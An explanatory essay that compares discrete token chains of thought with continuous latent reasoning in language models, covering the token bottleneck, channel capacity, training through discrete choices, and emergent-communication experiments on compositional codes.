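# Discrete tokens or continuous latents: which channel serves machine reasoning better

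## What passes from one step of reasoning to the next

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* at a time. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of a word. Most models do better on hard problems if they write out some working before the answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The network computes each step using long lists of numbers, called vectors, but it must reduce the last vector to a single token before starting the next step. This constraint is called the *discrete token bottleneck*.

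In a growing body of research, the model passes the vector itself, rather than a token, to the next step. The vector passed this way is called a *continuous latent*, and the method is called *latent reasoning* or, informally, *neuralese*. The usual argument for it is bandwidth, since a vector has room for thousands of times as much information as a word. The arithmetic is correct, but it proves much less than it seems to because of how a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, produces a token.

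### One step of generation

The model stores a vector, called an *embedding*, for each item in its vocabulary. To process a token, it looks up the token's embedding and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which lets the current position draw on earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward sublayer, which then transforms each position's vector on its own (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020, *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*). A layer's output vector at one position is a *hidden state*. For example, OLMo-2-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

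The model turns its final layer's hidden state, h, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on models that reason about time series, writes this as p = softmax(W·h / τ). The matrix W has one row per token, so W·h gives one score per token. Softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top scores. The software then draws one token from this distribution or takes the most likely one.

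The model feeds the sampled token back into its first layer as input. In the notation of *Tyler* (2026), another paper on latent reasoning, the next input sequence is the old one with the new token's embedding added at the end: x(t+1) = [x(t); emb(a(t))]. The model then repeats the same process for the next position.

Suppose a model is working out 7 × 8 + 5. After "7 × 8 =", the top hidden state strongly favours "56". The software picks "56" and looks up its embedding, which becomes the input to the bottom layers at the next position. Those layers receive nothing else from the top of the stack, so they don't receive its information about the runner-up candidates or any partial work on the addition.

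### What sampling leaves in place

The model carries more than the text from one step to the next. In every layer, each position produces two further vectors, a *key* and a *value*. A later position produces a *query*, compares it with the stored keys, and takes a weighted mixture of the values. To avoid recomputing the keys and values at every step, the software stores them for all past tokens at every layer, which is how *Beyond Speedup* (2026) defines the *key-value cache*. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the model fills the cache for the whole prompt at once (prefill), then extends it with each token it generates (decoding).

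In OLMo-2-7B, each token adds about 4.2 million bits to the key-value cache, and later steps can read all of them. The keys and values are as wide as the hidden state, so the cache stores 32 layers × 2 vectors × 4,096 numbers per token, at 16 bits per number.

But cached results can only move up the stack. Layer 20 makes its keys and values from the output of layer 19, and only layer 20 at later positions attends to them. A result that first appears in the output of layer 19 can therefore enter a later position at layer 20, but it can never get to layer 3. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such states "depth-frozen" and point out that the output of the top layer never enters the cache. Only the sampled token travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

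Fan and colleagues showed how this limits a model that cannot write out intermediate steps. They gave small transformers a sequence of 100 moves on a grid and asked for the final position. The transformers got 68% right, while a modified version, whose layers could all read a blend of every earlier layer's output, got 100%. On short programs with three variables, the scores were 33.7% and 99.1%, and increasing the ordinary transformer from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. In the ordinary transformer, each update to a variable moves its current value up a layer, so after enough updates there are no layers left.

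Fan and colleagues remark that a person would find the grid task trivial because they could write down the current position after every move. Chain of thought lets a transformer do the same. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer and passes through all the layers, so T tokens through L layers allow a chain of up to T × L layer computations, each building on the one before. The length of this chain is the computation's *serial depth*. A token can carry very few bits and still let the computation continue through another L layers, provided they are the right bits. So how much the bottleneck limits reasoning depends on how often the model has something in its last layers that it needs in its first layers and can't put into a word or two.

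### The capacity sum, and what it leaves out

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can convey at most 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times as many. These figures almost exactly match OLMo-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 100,352. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) do the same calculation for a model with a smaller hidden state and get roughly 15 bits against 40,960, a ratio of about 2,700.

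Both figures are ceilings, and real traffic runs far below them.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy here is the model's uncertainty about the next token, and so the average amount of information gained when that token is sampled. It was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is less than one bit whether the paper's unit is bits or nats. The uncertain positions tended to be words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern over 45.9 million tokens from three other models, with the least uncertain 60% of tokens adding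 almost nothing to the total entropy.

Low-entropy tokens can still be useful. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is at the top layer, after the model has done the computation. Among the lowest-entropy tokens in the AIME data were parts of mathematical expressions, and the "56" after "7 × 8 =" is presumably one of these. The top layer has already computed the 56, but the lower layers can use it only after the token is fed back in. Low entropy shows that the model's free choices use little of the channel's 16.6 bits, but it doesn't measure how much the model gains from passing a finished result back to the lower layers.

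Vectors have far more unused capacity than tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can read from one input vector. They froze the model, put a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it with at least 99% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens this way. Because a model can guess much of any ordinary text, they also measured how much uncertainty the vector itself removed, which was about 4,870 bits for ordinary text and 4,540 for random words. Either figure is around 7% of the nominal capacity of a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers.

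Even 7% is too high an estimate for latent reasoning, because Kuratov and colleagues tuned each vector separately for its own text, which no model does while it reasons. Networks that compress text in the ordinary way, by passing it through an encoder, store about ten tokens per vector without loss, which would be roughly 170 bits. Nobody has shown that reasoning needs lossless storage, so a useful latent may hold more, but 170 bits is a better first guess than 65,536.

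*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the usable capacity of a latent as d_eff × log₂ B bits, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively vary independently and B is the number of levels the reader can distinguish in each. In a hypothetical model with 100 such coordinates and four levels in each, one latent would carry 200 bits, the equivalent of twelve tokens. Measurements also suggest a practical limit of this kind. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B and found that it grew with the length of the preceding text, then levelled off at a value specific to each layer.

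The text a model reads also takes more tokens than its information content requires. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the facts an agent must remember in its benchmark come to between 110 and 281 bits, which would fit into 7 to 17 tokens under a perfect code. Language models can't read such a code and need the facts spelled out, so the paper measures the length of a readable version separately from the facts' content in bits.

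### Discrete is one thing, language another

The channel between reasoning steps may be discrete or continuous, and whether it uses human language is a separate choice. Writers on latent reasoning often treat "tokens" and "words" as the same, as if giving up one meant giving up both.

Ordinary chain of thought is discrete and linguistic. Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, is neither. The informative cases are methods that mix these properties. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes *planning tokens*. Researchers group the hidden states of many reasoning steps into clusters, give each cluster a new symbol, and have the model write one of these symbols before each step. The symbols come from a finite set but belong to no language. The survey also describes filler tokens, strings of dots that have no meaning but still help on some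 tasks because the model computes something at every dot. Some other methods feed back a weighted average of word embeddings, such as 60% "add" and 40% "multiply", which is continuous but stays close to the vocabulary. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) groups several of these methods together.

The distinction between natural language and discrete tokens matters when interpreting an experiment. Chen and colleagues criticize written reasoning on two grounds. First, many of its tokens, such as "so" and "the", serve grammar and contribute little to the reasoning. This is a problem with English, and a discrete code designed for reasoning could omit those words. Second, some of the model's states are hard to put into words, and something is lost in the process. This loss might be caused by language or by having to choose one symbol from a list, and only an experiment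 that changes one of these at a time can show which.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) offers a little evidence that the amount of information each symbol could carry may not have been what limited its model on easy problems. The model reasons in invented discrete symbols, and its accuracy on four sets of grade-school problems rose as the number of available symbols grew from 2,500 to 10,000. From 10,000 to 40,000, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly, even though the larger set allows two more bits per symbol. The paper's explanation is that many of the symbols were under-used.

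### How a network learns through a choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training software works backwards through the computation to find how a slight change in each number would raise or lower the error, then shifts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers it. A discrete choice of token interrupts this process, because a slight change in a token's score usually leaves the chosen token, and therefore the error, unchanged. When a change pushes the score past a threshold, the output jumps. The slope of the error with respect to the score is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

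Ordinary language-model training does not have to pass gradients through sampled tokens. The text already exists, so the model receives the true previous token at every position and trains on all positions at once, a method called *parallel teacher forcing*. The problem arises when a network must generate its own intermediate symbols with no text to copy.

One remedy is *vector quantisation*. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) built it into an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The network keeps a *codebook* of K learned vectors. The encoder produces a continuous vector, and the decoder receives only the nearest codebook vector. Suppose the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) and the nearest entry is (1, 0). The decoder works with (1, 0), and the backward pass shows that the error would fall if the second number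 were a little higher. Rounding to the nearest entry has no true gradient, so the correction computed for (1, 0) is applied unchanged to (0.9, 0.2). After enough such corrections, the encoder's output is nearer to a different entry, and the symbol changes.

This pretence is the *straight-through* gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces it to a lecture that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2012, and calls it clearly biased: with one layer the correction has the right sign, with several it may not. It works well enough that people still use it. Because it skips over the rounding, the codebook itself gets no signal from the reconstruction error, and van den Oord and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training objective:

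‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's output, e is the chosen codebook vector, and "sg" means that the software treats what is inside the brackets as a constant. The first term pulls the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the second, the commitment loss, pulls the output towards the entry. The paper sets β, the weight on the commitment loss, to 0.25 and reports much the same result for values from 0.1 to 2.0. The discrete model did slightly worse than a continuous one on small photographs, needing 4.67 bits per dimension compared with 4.51 (lower is better).

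*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes a common failure called *codebook collapse*, in which the network uses a few entries heavily and neglects the rest. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024), Fifty, Junkins and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the straight-through gradient, which discards all information about where the output lay relative to the entry it was rounded to. Their method treats the rounding as a rotation and a rescaling, so that angle and distance affect the gradient. It improved codebook use and reconstruction across 11 training set-ups.

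*Gumbel-softmax* takes another route and blurs the choice itself. One can sample from a list of probabilities π by adding random noise g, of a particular shape named after Emil Gumbel, to each log-probability and taking the largest. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced "taking the largest" with a softmax:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

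The result is a mixture of all the options, and gradients can pass through it. At a high temperature τ, the mixture is smooth and easy to learn from but doesn't resemble a discrete choice. As τ falls towards zero, the mixture approaches a discrete choice but the gradients become erratic, so training usually starts with a high τ and then lowers it. If the network must commit to one option even during training, a straight-through variant uses the discrete choice in the forward pass and the mixture in the backward pass. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) still uses this variant and reports that it is effective despite the bias in its gradients.

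Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient through the choice. The model makes its choices at random, something scores the outcome, and the software raises the probability of those choices in proportion to the score. In the basic version, REINFORCE, the update is the score times the gradient of the log-probability of what the model chose. The update points in the right direction on average, but any single estimate is very noisy because credit for many choices has to be worked out from one final score. When Jang and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits that used categorical symbols internally, the loss was 110.6 with REINFORCE, 107.8 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 101.5 with plain Gumbel-softmax.

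Developers train today's reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and discrete tokens make this easier. The softmax gives every token a probability, which training can raise or lower. A hidden state passed to the next step without any randomness has no such probability, so training latent reasoning this way requires adding noise or finding some other workaround.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

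If a model that passes vectors beats one that writes tokens, the vectors may be the reason, or the model may have had more of something else. Chen and colleagues say that for methods that build latent steps into pretraining, it is hard to separate better reasoning from added capacity. A fair test would match the models on size, training data, training compute, serial depth, and the computing resources needed to run them, but it is usually impossible to match all five at once.

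Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing each token. According to *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), a model that runs L layers R times has an effective depth of L × R with the parameters of an L-layer model, but normally needs R times the cache. Running 12 layers four times therefore gives the depth of a 48-layer model with a quarter of its layer parameters, but takes far more resources to run than an ordinary 12-layer model.

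Extra passes over the same text increase computation without adding data. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained one of their models on 400 billion tokens, with three passes for a quarter of the batches, and count this as equal to 600 billion tokens of ordinary training. A standard model can match it on data, with a third less computation, or on computation, with 50% more text, and it is best to report both comparisons.

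Serial depth is the easiest difference between the two channels to overlook. In a 32-layer model, a written chain of 200 tokens allows 6,400 sequential layer computations, while six latent steps allow 192. If the latent model does worse, the cause may be this lack of depth rather than the use of vectors. Filler dots help test whether a gain from latent steps comes from the vectors or only from extra computation. The dots give the model more positions to compute at, but they are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no results forward and do not add serial depth. If latent steps do no better than an equal number of dots, the vectors' contents are not helping.

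Token counts can be a misleading measure of computation, since a latent step that passes through every layer of the model takes about as much computation as a written token. Prompt and output tokens also take different amounts of time, because the model can process a prompt in parallel but must produce its output step by step. The method of Wang, Cai and colleagues adds under 1% to the computation for each generated token, but its stronger variant reads the prompt twice. The second reading matters little for a short question with a long answer, but a good deal for a long document with a one-line answer.

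## Agents that invent a language: small vocabularies and compositional messages

One argument for the discrete bottleneck predates reasoning models. It comes from *emergent communication*, a field in which researchers give small neural networks a task they can solve only by exchanging messages, and let them develop a code. Many in the field expect a small set of symbols to help. With too few symbols to give every object its own name, the networks have to build messages from reusable parts, as English does with "red circle". The meaning of a message then follows from the meanings of its parts, a property called *compositionality*, and the code should also work for objects the networks have never encountered.

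*CtD* (2026), a paper on teaching networks such codes, calls the benefit of a restricted discrete channel a "key assumption" of the field. The assumption still shapes new work such as *Math Takes Two* (2026), a benchmark that allows agents eight tokens when they invent a notation for simple visual mathematics.

If the assumption is right, compressing a model's state into tokens might improve its reasoning as well as make it readable. The experiments only partly support this, and their strongest evidence is more about which agents have to learn the code than about the width of the channel.

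### The signalling game

The basic experiment is a *signalling game*, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a string of symbols. A receiver, which isn't shown what the sender saw, reads the string and must either pick the object out of a line-up or report its attributes. Both are neural networks, and they get the same score. The symbols start out meaningless, and training favours any use of them that leads to right answers. Researchers usually train the sender with reinforcement learning or Gumbel-softmax.

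Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. There are four objects, and each message has two letters, each of them a or b. Here are two codes that the networks might settle on:

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba |
| red box | ba | aa |
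| blue circle | ab | ab |
| red circle | bb | bb |

In the compositional code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the arbitrary code, the first letter has no fixed meaning, since b stands for blue on a box but red on a circle. Each object still has its own message, so both codes get a perfect score on these four objects.

Suppose training covers only the first three objects, and the red circle first appears in the test. With the compositional code, the sender can take "b" for red from the red box's message and "b" for circle from the blue circle's. A receiver that has learned the same parts will read the new message, "bb", correctly. With the arbitrary code, the same procedure gives "a" for red and "b" for circle, but "ab" already means blue circle, so the receiver picks the wrong object. In a game this small, the sender could find "bb" by elimination, but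 that stops working once there are several unseen objects and many spare messages.

Most codes that work are arbitrary. Ren and colleagues count 256 ways of assigning the four messages to the four objects. Only 24 of these are unambiguous, meaning that every object has its own message, and only eight of the 24 are compositional. The compositional share shrinks fast as the number of objects grows. With two attributes of eight values each and two-symbol messages from an alphabet of eight, their formulas give about 3 billion compositional codes among roughly 10⁸⁹ unambiguous ones. If networks kept the first code that worked, they would practically never find a compositional one, so something in the game or the training has to favour compositional codes.

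To compare codes that fall between the extremes, researchers mostly use *topographic similarity*. For every pair of objects, one counts how many attributes differ, and then how many single-symbol edits turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the correlation between the two sets of distances:

ρ = corr( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ) ), over all pairs of objects i and j

Here x is an object and m is its message. The toy world has six pairs of objects. In the compositional code, two messages always differ in as many letters as their objects differ in attributes, so ρ = 1. In the arbitrary code, blue box and blue circle share a colour but their messages ("ba" and "ab") are two edits apart, while blue box and red circle share nothing but their messages are one edit apart. Over all six pairs, ρ = −0.5. Ren and colleagues give 0.5 for this code, which is the value you get if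 you also count each object's distance to itself, which is always zero.

The measure can underrate a compositional language. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) constructed a miniature language in which every message position described exactly one attribute. It scored only 0.82, because two positions together described one of the attributes. They therefore added a stricter measure, *positional disentanglement*. Each position's score is the difference between the information it gives about the attribute it is most informative about and the information it gives about the next most, divided by the position's entropy. The average over positions is 1 if each position describes a single attribute, and near 0 if every position mixes them.

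### Fewer symbols, less memory

Later papers often cite *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that compositional codes need a narrow channel. Its game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One network, the answerer, sees an object, and another, the questioner, has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. They do this once more, and then the questioner names the two values. Kottur and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The reward was 1 if both values were correct and −10 otherwise.

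All three versions of the game reached 100% on the training objects. They differed a good deal on unseen ones, where a random guess would be right one time in sixteen:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory between rounds | Both attributes right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | kept | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | kept | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | wiped | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols on each side, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, so it had no way to describe a new object. With twelve answer symbols, the networks still didn't use one per attribute value, although there were exactly enough to do so. The meaning of the second answer depended on the first, and the same symbol described different attributes in different tasks. The symbols had consistent meanings only in the last version, where the answerer could no longer distinguish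 the first round from the second, so a reply had to mean the same thing in both. When the question was about colour, for example, "1" always meant blue.

The last version both cuts the answer symbols from twelve to four and wipes the memory. Kottur and colleagues report no run with only one of these changes, so either could account for most of the jump from 38.5% to 74.4%. The test is also small, with about 13 unseen objects.

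*Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compares two codes for objects that come in five shapes and five colours. A code that numbers the 25 combinations needs five bits per message, while a compositional code needs six, three for the shape and three for the colour. But the compositional code requires a network to store only ten entries instead of 25. Composition saves memory but uses more bandwidth, so an extremely narrow channel hinders it.

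Resnick and colleagues used a far larger world, with six attributes of ten values each and therefore a million possible objects. The sender had to describe an object in a binary string, whose length they varied from 19 to 25 bits. Twenty bits are just enough to give every object its own number, while encoding each attribute separately takes 24, four bits per attribute. They also varied the size of the networks, up to about 1.5 million parameters, and trained each combination of message length and network size ten times.

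No model learned the task with 20 bits or fewer. Fully compositional codes appeared at 24 bits, and models that learned the task with fewer bits had to use codes that mixed the attributes. Resnick and colleagues had also predicted an upper limit on network size, above which networks would memorise the training set instead of learning its structure. A few runs did memorise, including one in which a network with 971,400 parameters got every training example right and every validation example wrong. But such runs were rare at every size tested, and the predicted limit never appeared.

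### Generalizing without composition

Chaabouni and colleagues tested the assumption made so far, that composition is what lets a code handle new objects. They used a simpler game than Kottur's, in which the receiver reads one message and must report every attribute of the object. They varied the number of attributes from two to four, the number of values from 4 to 100, and the length and alphabet of the messages, always allowing at least as many possible messages as objects. They held out 10% of the combinations and analysed only runs in which the agents had learned the rest almost perfectly.

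The size of the world mattered most. With two attributes, accuracy on unseen combinations was zero when each attribute had ten values, making 100 objects, and above 90% when each had 100 values. More training examples can't be the whole explanation, because Chaabouni and colleagues also drew the same number of objects, 10,000, from larger and larger worlds, and accuracy fell from 92.7% with 100 values per attribute to 66.7% with 140 and 22.8% with 200. Seeing each value in combination with many others helped the networks generalize. Kottur's 64 objects are at the small end of this range, and Chaabouni and colleagues warn against concluding from such small worlds that networks need special constraints to generalize.

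They then tested whether more compositional languages generalized better. Only four of 141 settings showed a significant correlation on any of their three measures of compositionality. Many languages generalized well without being very compositional. In the setting they examined most closely, languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity. But highly compositional languages nearly always generalized well. Of all the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% got more than 80% of unseen combinations right.

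One of the better languages described two attributes with three symbols. The second and third positions each described mainly one attribute, but a few of the symbols used there were ambiguous. The symbol in the first position, which was not tied to either attribute, resolved the ambiguity. English often uses context in the same way, as when "river" shows which sense of "bank" is meant.

A narrow channel didn't help in these games. In worlds large enough for generalization, the narrowest channel that could be made to work had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as there were objects, and widening it further did not reduce accuracy on new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues note that this contradicts Kottur's claim. Topographic similarity did fall as the channel widened, so the networks used the extra room for less regular codes.

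In two experiments, described in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) found that non-compositional languages could generalize as well as compositional ones or better, depending on the task. This undermines a common test for composition. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that researchers used to check whether agents that had seen blue things and square things could describe their first blue square. Success shows that the code generalizes, but not whether it does so through composition.

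*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) softens this result. It found that the regularity of a language correlates strongly with generalization early in training, and that the correlation fades once the language is regular enough to generalize reliably. Chaabouni and colleagues measured only finished runs, when the correlation would be expected to have faded. The 2025 paper also argues that emergent languages, like human languages, often have several ways of saying one thing, and that the usual measures wrongly count this variety as a lack of structure. Some regularity may therefore be necessary, but a network can do just as well on new cases with a language that is far from fully regular.

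### Codes that new learners can pick up

Chaabouni and colleagues did find that more compositional codes tended to be easier for new receivers to learn. They froze the senders from 30 games whose codes generalized well and trained new receivers from scratch on their messages. In their main setting, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with how fast a new receiver of the original design learned the code, and at 0.80 with how well it then handled unseen combinations. For a receiver with a different architecture, the correlations were weaker, at 0.35 and 0.50, but still significant.

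Ren and colleagues built a training method on this advantage. *Iterated learning* comes from research on the evolution of human language, and its central idea is that a language has to survive being taught. Each generation in their version goes through three phases:

1. A new sender, with random parameters, learns from a limited number of examples of the previous sender's messages. A new receiver then learns from the new sender.
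2. The two play the game together and learn from their successes, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
3. The sender describes the objects, and its messages become the teaching material for the next generation.

The method works because networks learn regular patterns before they learn exceptions. Ren and colleagues trained a new sender on an irregular code, and partway through training its messages were more regular than the ones it was copying. It reproduced the irregularities only after more training. If training stops early, the next generation learns from the more regular version, and the gains in regularity accumulate over many generations.

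Each new sender therefore needs neither too little teaching nor too much. With 100 rounds of lessons, the sender learned almost nothing, and topographic similarity averaged 0.20 over the last ten of 80 generations. With 2,000 rounds it reached 0.94. With 8,000 it fell to 0.84, because senders had time to learn the irregularities too. The channel had the same width throughout, so the differences came from how much each learner saw.

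Ren and colleagues tested the result on 64 objects, with eight held out. The networks got 84.7% of the unseen objects right when both sender and receiver were replaced every generation, 59.8% when only the sender was, 9.4% when only the receiver was, and 13.6% when neither was. With half the objects held out, replacing both gave 55.8% and replacing neither gave 10.2%. Across many runs, topographic similarity correlated at 0.93 with accuracy on unseen objects.

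That last figure seems to conflict with the near-absence of correlations in Chaabouni's 141 settings, probably in large part because the worlds differ in size. In a world of 64 objects, networks without special help hardly generalize, so the runs that do are those with a regular code. With 10,000 objects, the training data contain enough combinations for less regular codes to generalize too. Ren and colleagues also varied the amount of teaching between runs, which produced wide variation in both structure and accuracy.

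Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, applied iterated learning to harder material: simulated videos of balls sliding down a ramp and bouncing. Networks watched the videos and described them to a receiver, which had to judge which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. Each message had two symbols from an alphabet of five. With new receivers every 40 passes through the data, 43 of 80 runs (54%) produced a compositional code, compared with 20% of runs without replacement. The compositional runs got 79.3% of unseen combinations right and the others 75.9%, a small but real difference. A control with a single symbol from an alphabet of 25, which has the same capacity but no separate positions, got 71.2%.

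In the same experiments, Kaszyński also doubled the message to four symbols. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 76.7% to 87.1%, but the share of compositional runs fell to 35%. As in Chaabouni, a wider channel gave less structure and better generalization. When four senders each saw part of the video and sent two symbols, all 80 runs became compositional and accuracy reached 98.3%. Kaszyński attributes this to the number of senders, and uses the four-symbol runs as a control to rule out bandwidth. But the four senders sent eight symbols in total, twice as many as in the control, so bandwidth may still be part of the explanation.

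Numbers are a harder case. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019), agents communicated the counts of two kinds of object. Iterated learning produced compositional codes when the input listed the two counts in order, and fairly regular codes when the input was an image, but no compositional codes when it was an unordered bag of objects. The way the sender represents its input limits what it can express compositionally.

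In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (Mihai, Weber and Franzon, 2026), agents communicated only a number, without iterated learning. The sender saw one to five dots and described how many there were using either discrete tokens or a sketch of a few straight lines, which is a continuous message. Both channels worked well for the numbers used in training. For larger numbers, the token senders reused their message for the largest number they knew, and the sketchers drew one picture for all of them, though they did somewhat better than chance on average. Neither channel produced compound numerals like "twenty-one". Mihai and colleagues point out that a number, unlike a coloured shape, doesn't come with parts to name. Making the channel discrete wasn't enough to produce a system of tens and units.

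### Changing the channel itself

Most of these games keep the channel discrete and vary its width. A better test of discreteness is to vary that.

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, first measured how much information senders transmit. In one game the sender sees an eight-bit number and the receiver already knows some of the bits. The sender could transmit all eight, but its messages carried close to the number of bits the receiver lacked. The effect was stronger at lower Gumbel-softmax temperatures, which make messages more discrete during training. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) covered a much wider range of settings and found a tendency looser than strict minimization, with a correlation of 0.57 between task success and message entropy.

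Kharitonov and colleagues then asked whether sending so little information protects against overfitting. Their networks had to sort images of two handwritten digits into ten classes. The sender saw the image and passed a message, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, to the receiver, which named the class. In one test they shuffled all the training labels, so that the networks could succeed only by memorising the images. With an ordinary continuous connection in place of the channel, the networks memorised almost the whole set within 150 passes through the data. With a Gumbel-softmax channel at temperature 10, which is only loosely discrete, they reached 80% within 200 passes. At temperature 1 they were still well below 20%.

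When only half the labels were wrong, all the networks first learned the correct half and scored about 97% on clean test images. The continuous networks and the loosely discrete one then memorised the errors, and their test accuracy fell. The accuracy of the network at temperature 1 did not fall. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of information that must pass between sender and receiver for them to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels together. Consistent with this explanation, at the low temperature an extra layer of neurons helped the networks memorise much more when it was placed before the channel than after it.

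The more discrete networks were also more robust to adversarial images, in which an attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the error. The most robust network was trained at a temperature of 0.1.

This is the best evidence in the field that a discrete channel does something useful by itself, but the cause is uncertain. A plain softmax at the same temperature, without the random noise of Gumbel-softmax, memorised as readily as the open connection. Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that the noise is essential to the resistance to overfitting. But noise alone wasn't enough, since the channel at temperature 10 had it too. Neither baseline was a continuous channel with similarly strong noise, so a noisy vector might offer the same protection. Resistance to memorising also helps only if the details are worthless. A reasoning model that needs to carry forward a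 ten-digit intermediate result gains nothing from a channel that makes arbitrary detail hard to pass on.

*Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022) compared three kinds of message: a continuous vector, a vector with each number rounded to one of a few levels, and Gumbel-softmax symbols. Depending on the game, the receiver had to identify an object, an image or a sentence from a customer's query to a bank, sometimes among thousands of candidates. Rounded messages did as well as continuous ones in every game. Both identified the objects perfectly, even among 10,000 candidates, while Gumbel-softmax did much worse as candidates were added. Whether the rounding began during training or only afterwards made little difference.

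This result shows that discrete messages can match continuous ones, in the sense that rounding did not hurt performance. It is much weaker evidence about a bottleneck, because the rounded messages could carry far more information than the task required. In the best configurations, a rounded message usually had 100 positions with ten levels each, which allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages, or about 332 bits. Identifying one of 10,000 objects takes 13.3 bits. The single-symbol Gumbel-softmax channel had at most 100 different messages, so it was bound to fail on a test with 1,000 objects. A version that sent several symbols in a row allowed a million messages and still did poorly, which Carmeli and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training it.

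Rounded messages could work with far fewer than 332 bits. With two levels per position, a 50-position message gave nearly perfect accuracy on the objects. Those 50 bits are still almost four times the minimum, consistent with the extra capacity that networks needed in Chaabouni's and Resnick's games. Carmeli and colleagues didn't measure compositionality. They left out topographic similarity because it didn't track accuracy in their games, as in others.

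### From a message to a note

In all these games a receiver has to learn the sender's code, and the strongest evidence is that compositional codes helped new receivers learn quickly from few examples. This evidence applies less well to a model that writes a chain of thought, because the model reads its own messages. The same parameters write and read each reasoning token, and the two roles train together from beginning to end. No new reader has to learn the code, so a private, irregular one would do the model little harm.

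Kottur's networks settled on consistent symbols only when the answerer could not remember the previous round. A transformer has a key-value cache, so it can let a symbol's meaning depend on what came before, much as Kottur's answerer did with twelve symbols. Resnick's model is the closest to a network that writes to itself, because its sender and receiver are two halves of one autoencoder. Given enough bits, it found compositional codes without any new learners, so replacing learners isn't strictly necessary. But that model also had no memory to use, since the second half received only the string.

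The case for ordinary text is stronger. Many generations of children have learned English, each from a limited sample of what adults say. If iterated learning is even roughly right about where composition comes from, a language model that reasons in English uses a code that is already compositional. Human language would then have an advantage over both vectors and discrete symbols that a model invents during training, since neither has such a history.

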